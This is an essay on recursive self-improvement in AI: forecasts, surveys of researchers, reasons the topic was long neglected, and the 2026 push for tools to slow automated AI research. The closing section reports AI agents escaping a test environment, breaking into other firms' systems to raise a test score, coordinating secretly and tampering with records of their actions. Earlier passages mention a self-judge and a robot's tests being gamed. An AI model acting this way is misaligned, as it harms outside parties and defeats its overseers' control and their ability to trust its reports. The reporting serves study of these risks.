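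- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and faster progress removes each bottleneck in turn.
- **Fizzle.** The share also grows, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks resist automation and limit the speed of everything else.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

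The workshop found that new evidence may not resolve the dispute. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a limit to their general intelligence, while believers blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, believers expect the rest to follow, but sceptics reply that these were the tasks that are easy to specify and check.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to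 automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample can't show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations.

Researchers named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two said that AI can easily produce many ideas, and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. This view seems more accurate, and it is another case of the evaluator problem.

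Forecasts differ widely too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build a successor without tripling the pace of progress.

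### The best replies on each side

Sceptics can point out that in farming, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The same may be true of AI research, where recent rapid progress has coincided with huge increases in staff and computing.

Believers reply that automation would provide the extra researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that would supply 20 million AI researchers, though they say the number could be ten times higher or lower. Such a workforce could cause a large one-off acceleration even if much of its work were duplicated. If the rate of progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousandfold increase in researchers would still make progress about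 32 times as fast.

Sceptics answer that these researchers would have to share the laboratory's chips with one another and with their experiments. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present models, and that all the capacity would go to research.

Time is another constraint. A large training run can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.2, every doubling after the thirteenth would have to take less than three months. Believers can reply that post-training improves an existing model without repeating the whole run, and that better algorithms shorten the run. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but don't know the limits of either.

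An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities needed to improve algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. AI might become very good at tasks with quick, reliable tests, including much of AI research, but remain mediocre where data are scarce or results take years, which would be RSI without AGI. Believers in RSI expect some of the gains to spread, for example if AI researchers discover a way for models to learn new skills from much less data.

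The case for recursive self-improvement is strong enough to justify preparing seriously for it, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the gains will compound. Sceptics have shown several ways the process could stall, but not that any of them will stop it.

### Measurements that would decide

The most direct measurement would be a swap test on a real laboratory's research. Older and newer models would each look for ways to improve the training of large models, and independent staff would compare what they found. Testing two models would show whether the newer one finds better improvements, and testing a series of them would show whether the gain per generation is growing or shrinking.

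Cunningham and colleagues also want randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. The threshold is a 15% difference per index point, which would be hard to detect between models one point apart but compounds to a doubling over five points.

To test for a compute bottleneck, a laboratory could give some teams more researchers, others more computing power, and others both. Using AI agents as the extra researchers would make this cheaper, and asking managers how much faster they would progress in each case would be cheaper still. If extra researchers achieve little unless computing power also grows, Whitfill and Wu's second result is closer to the truth. The trial should include experiments of several sizes, because methods that work on small models may fail on large ones.

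The companies already have some useful figures. Estimating *r* properly requires knowing how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how they use computing and researchers' time, and that governments set up confidential reporting of the most sensitive figures. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and some uses of computing from public sources.

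Records of how researchers spend their time would help distinguish Amdahl's law from the expanding pie. If people are still doing the same few tasks year after year, those tasks are the bottleneck. If people keep moving on to kinds of work that didn't exist before, automation is creating new work for them as it removes the old. If researchers have less and less to do while progress speeds up with computing held constant, the believers are right.

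## Why most researchers did not pursue it, and why that changed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a well-known idea for about sixty years before many people worked on it. Most explanations are guesses made afterwards, because researchers rarely write down why they left a subject alone. Two fit the timing well. Until recently, no program was much good at improving other programs, and training bigger networks on more data was a more reliable way to make progress. There is better evidence that researchers were embarrassed about the "technological singularity", but that explains less of the delay.

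### How little work there was

In the first stage of their survey, Chen and colleagues found fewer than ten papers on the topic per quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The growth of AI research as a whole accounts for little of this increase. Submissions to the ICLR conference rose by 68% in a year, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Reflections on ICLR 2026* (2026), a blog post by the trading firm IMC. At that rate, the number of papers per quarter would have roughly tripled over the survey's period, but it grew more than fiftyfold.

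The true increase was probably smaller, because the survey capped the results for each query in a way that favoured recent, active topics. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also still uncommon. In October 2026, Zihan Chen and colleagues searched for preprints that used it or a close variant and found 173, of which 114 were eligible for their audit.

Conferences took up the subject too. Setlur, Kang and colleagues organised an ICLR workshop in April 2025 called *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*. A year later ICLR hosted the Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement, which the magazine Foom describes as the first formal workshop on RSI by name. Foom reports that the organisers expected more than 500 people. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers. ICLR (2026) accepted only 40 of 135 workshop proposals that year.

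### No system was good enough

In 2015 Yampolskiy described as a kind of "Catch 22" the objection that a machine might need more than human ability before it could start improving itself. Critics also accused RSI researchers of a "bootstrap fallacy", roughly the belief that a weak system can turn itself into a strong one. Ten years later, a researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that self-improvement has a "bootstrapping level". To reach it, a model must evaluate and rank its own answers, which models couldn't do until fairly recently.

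The earlier cases support this explanation. EURISKO's edits to its own control code always caused bugs. STOP comes close to a controlled experiment, since the same program with the same tests improved itself using GPT-4 and got worse using GPT-3.5. The timing also supports the explanation. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems of 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, while the best systems of 2026 can complete tasks that take hours or days.

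However, much of the research on RSI didn't require capable AI systems. Metz and colleagues' self-training optimisers of 2021, for example, didn't need a language model. People could also have worked on theory, tests and safeguards at any time, but few did. The weakness of AI systems is a better explanation for why there were so few working examples of RSI than for why so few people were interested in it.

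### Other work paid better

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described AI's recent progress in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. Once they had both, machines began to see and hear, and researchers could combine these abilities with decades of existing work on planning and reasoning, all without needing a system that modified itself.

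Even Yudkowsky accepted that AI could progress rapidly without recursive self-improvement. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. He wrote that the recent advances in Go had involved nothing he would "remotely consider" a seed AI, meaning an AI designed to improve itself.

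This explanation works for the years after neural networks took off, but not for the decades before. Selman notes that researchers hadn't predicted the advance and that many had abandoned neural networks. Someone choosing a topic in 1995 is unlikely to have passed over RSI to scale up networks, because few people expected scaling to work.

The best evidence for this explanation is how researchers responded when data began to run short. Setlur and colleagues justified their 2025 workshop on the grounds that models needed high-quality data faster than the internet could supply it, and proposed that models train on data they generate themselves. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress.

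Sakana AI similarly argues that Japan can't match the largest computing clusters and should therefore pursue self-improvement that needs few trials. Its ShinkaEvolve system, for example, solved optimisation problems with only 150 samples. But the companies with the most computing power have also taken up RSI, so a shortage of it can't be the only reason for the change.

### Networks had no code to edit

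Programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save memory when memory was expensive. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser in 2013 that once memory became cheap, programmers "mostly banished" the technique, because they no longer needed it and it still led to errors. Modern languages deliberately hide their internal workings, which lets them offer stronger guarantees about safety and performance. Languages in which a program could redefine almost anything were fashionable in the mid-1980s, but the computer scientist Christian Queinnec later called them a fad.

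Neural networks made self-editing look even less practical, because nobody can read and revise the numbers in a trained network as they would a program. But the harness around a language model can be read and revised that way, and Chen and colleagues call editing it the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

But readable code was not enough for self-improvement. EURISKO was written in Lisp, a language well suited to programs that edit programs, and it still couldn't improve its control loop. Neural networks also depend on readable code, because people train them with ordinary programs, such as the 630 lines that Karpathy's autoresearch agent worked on. Researchers had such programs in 2015, but no machine at the time could have understood much of them. So this explanation mostly reduces to the lack of capable systems.

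### There was nothing to measure

A program for a single task has clearly improved if it runs faster or makes fewer mistakes. Yampolskiy pointed out that a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to claim an overall improvement. He suggested measuring this with IQ tests designed for machines. Without an agreed measure, researchers working on self-improvement had no previous score to beat, a serious drawback in a field that relies heavily on benchmarks.

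Coding benchmarks solved part of the problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine reported a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a result that other researchers understood and could try to beat. But that score measures how well the finished agent codes, and it is much harder to measure whether the agent has become better at improving itself.

Most researchers didn't wait for the harder problem to be solved. Of the 90 studies in Zihan Chen and colleagues' audit that describe their own systems as RSI, 60% report results on tasks not used to choose the changes, and only 22% check the results of two or more complete reruns. The ICLR 2026 workshop's page lists evaluation as one of the things still missing.

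A lack of benchmarks therefore helps to explain the timing, but researchers needed a score they could publish, and it didn't have to measure recursion. Zihan Chen and colleagues describe what can go wrong as a result. In one study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same. In another, a robot's changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never managed the task the changes were meant for.

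### The subject sounded like science fiction

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and was sceptical of it overall.

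The group that studied the question suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Some panellists, however, wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and its possible forms. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly described the field's progress as somewhat disappointing. Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist.

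Researchers still described a stigma in 2025. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that raising the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at a leading company said academics felt they couldn't discuss it without losing funding, though this account of university life was second-hand. All the interviewees at leading companies said their colleagues discussed RSI regularly and that these discussions were encouraged. The stigma seems real, but the direct evidence for it comes from a handful of people.

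It also hid a good deal of private agreement. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some people ignored advanced machine intelligence or considered it science fiction. Yet when *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers how likely it was that the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct, their answers were evenly spread:

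| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

According to one argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half of the researchers surveyed gave this argument roughly even odds or better of being right, although hardly anyone was working on recursive self-improvement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that opinion had been "remarkably stable since 2016", with the median answer between 41% and 60% in each of three surveys.

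Most researchers probably left recursive self-improvement alone because it seemed far off, since disbelief can't be the main explanation. The question assumed that AI could already do nearly all research, and the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. A researcher could accept the argument and still think that work on it could wait for decades.

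Changes in opinion also came too early to explain the later surge in papers. Selman saw attitudes shift among a good fraction of AI researchers about five years after the panel, when machine perception began to work, but the papers came roughly a decade after that.

### Some thought it was impossible

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. It has four main steps:

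1. Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. Truly general intelligence doesn't exist.
2. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, which suggests that circumstances limit them more than their brains do.
3. Civilisation as a whole builds AI, and no individual could do it alone. A superhuman AI would be one more contributor and couldn't quickly build something greater than itself.
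4. Self-improving systems are already common. Better robots help to make better robots, and money earns more money. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns always slow such loops down, and science itself advances at a roughly constant rate.

To support the first step, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so a method that looks for patterns does better than chance in it. His example was Laplace's rule of succession. If a coin has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

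(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any flips, the estimated probability of heads is 1/2. After 73 heads in 100 flips, it is 74/102, or about 73%. The rule starts with no information about the coin, but it soon works well for any bias and loses little accuracy if the coin is fair. More general methods can learn more complicated patterns in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered the second step by pointing out that human brains are all very similar, so the cleverest human is a poor guide to the limits of machines, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's abilities don't show whether humans can reach the Moon. He answered the third by observing that AlphaGo Zero had, without human help, surpassed everything people had learned about Go. He also guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, even though they would have to wait for experiments.

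These replies deal well with the first two steps. The Go example is less convincing, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while most research has no equally clear test of success. On the fourth step, Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy but broadly agreed that science had recently advanced at a steady rate, which he blamed on bureaucracy. That left diminishing returns as Chollet's strongest objection. Economists have since tried to measure them, but their results are consistent with either outcome.

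Chollet's argument does not explain the neglect well. He made it half a century after Good's, and he rejected an explosion but not self-improvement, which he thought was everywhere. Someone who agreed with him completely could still have built a system that improved itself for a while and then levelled off. Yampolskiy's list of limits doesn't explain the neglect well either. He noted that physics restricts computation and that nobody can improve on a perfect checkers player, but neither fact shows that today's systems are near a limit. Almost none of the people Field and colleagues interviewed dismissed RSI outright.

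### Some thought it was too dangerous

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that the 2026 workshop was "unconscionable". He complained that researchers were treating RSI like "some random, arcane math problem" and ignoring its effects on society. Field and colleagues quote a similar position from a statement from Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

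Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, accepted that the organisers could have made safety more prominent and said that safety research would be very welcome. But he described RSI as at an early stage and wanted to encourage many different methods. His approach is reasonable for a technical workshop, though it only partly answers Krueger, because safeguards may be easier to design before the methods are in wide use.

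Jeff Clune has written the fullest defence of working on RSI. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, describes losing sleep over the question and gives three reasons for continuing:

- Superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and these benefits probably outweigh the risks.
- People will build self-improving AI anyway, so those who care about safety should take part.
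- The same methods can make AI safer. Rainbow Teaming, for example, automatically searches for a model's weaknesses so that its developers can fix them.

The second reason is the weakest. Even if someone would eventually build self-improving AI, a well-funded new company may bring the date forward, and everyone who joins for this reason makes the outcome harder to avoid. The third is true of the tools Clune names, but a tool that finds faults in a model doesn't need to improve itself. The first depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much worse it would be to wait, and the essay gives no estimate of either.

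Fear has probably kept some researchers away, since Clune expresses respect for people who choose not to do this work, but it can't explain why most stayed away. The AAAI panel thought large-scale loss of control unlikely, and in 2025 researchers at the leading companies continued to automate AI research while many of those interviewed ranked that automation among the most severe risks. At MIRI, concern about danger led people to study how to trust a self-improving system before anyone knew how to build one.

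### Some of it had other names

Yampolskiy lists terms that machine-learning researchers used for related work, including metalearning, metareasoning and lifelong learning. Newer papers use "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve". A search for "recursive self-improvement" would therefore miss much of the relevant work, including most research on learned optimisers. Chen and colleagues say the newer terms also hide large differences in ambition.

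Counting meta-learning research reduces the gap but doesn't close it, because in most meta-learning a fixed procedure written by people still makes the improvements. Exceptions such as Metz and colleagues' optimisers are rare.

Since RSI became fashionable, the opposite problem has appeared, and some of the apparent growth in RSI research is growth in the use of the label. The 2026 workshop accepted 106 papers, not counting its four talks, and only two have "recursive self-improvement" in their titles. Three of the 106 are about machine unlearning, or making a model forget part of what it has learned. Others deal with video depth estimation and teaching skills to a four-legged robot.

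### Which reasons researchers gave

| Explanation | Is it a documented motive? | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| No capable system | Partly; critics made the argument at the time, and a researcher confirmed it in 2025 | The lack of working systems |
| Better returns elsewhere | No, a reconstruction, though the data shortage is a documented reason for the later change | The neglect after neural networks took off |
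| No code to edit | Documented for programmers in general, reconstructed for AI researchers | Little by itself |
| No benchmark | No, though complaints about definitions are documented | Why papers followed coding benchmarks |
| Association with the singularity | Yes, in a few interviews and the 2009 report | Silence in universities |
| Impossibility | Documented as an argument, rarely as anyone's reason for avoiding the work | Little |
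| Danger | Yes, for some people | Individual decisions to stay away |
| Other names | A fact about vocabulary, with no motive recorded | Part of the apparent gap |

Stigma and danger are the best-documented reasons for avoiding recursive self-improvement, but they don't explain well why researchers took it up when they did. The availability of capable systems and the returns on other work explain the timing much better, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. A history based only on what researchers said would probably overstate the role of stigma.

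### What changed

Language models that could write code removed the main technical obstacle, and software tests could check their work automatically. Sakana AI says its 2024 LLM-Squared project, in which a language model invented a new method for training language models, showed it that models could begin research on improving themselves. Chan and colleagues explain that AI research in particular attracted this effort because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the kind of work AI companies understand best.

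AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine followed in May 2025. By early 2026 the RSI workshop was on the ICLR program. According to the workshop's abstract (ICLR, 2026), RSI was "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems".

Large investments came next. Clune, Richard Socher and others founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Sakana AI opened its RSI Lab. OpenAI advertised a job preventing risks from self-improving systems, paying $295,000 to $445,000.

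The phrase then spread well beyond research. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) traces this to Anthropic's report on how much of its code Claude was writing. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw both "some marketing" and sincere belief in that report, and the analyst Michael Spencer noted that several of the largest new funding rounds had gone to start-ups in this area. Commercial interest has certainly increased the attention RSI gets and probably the number of papers that use the term. But it sped up the change rather than starting it, since the first successful coding agents came before most of the money.

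Some prominent researchers have changed their position too. Eric Horvitz co-chaired the 2009 panel, which recommended reassuring the public. He also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper, along with Clune, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper calls preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority, including for heads of government.

Others remain cautious. Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI in March 2026, told Schlak that people still have to choose which code to improve and that "the real gap" is verification. Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

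### A request for the means to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Chan and colleagues add that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

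A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

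Clark's *Import AI 467* reproduces the full letter. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and political tools for a joint slowdown. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

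OpenAI itself supported the idea. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's statement that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The letter gives no date for that point and doesn't commit its signatories to stop automating AI research in the meantime.
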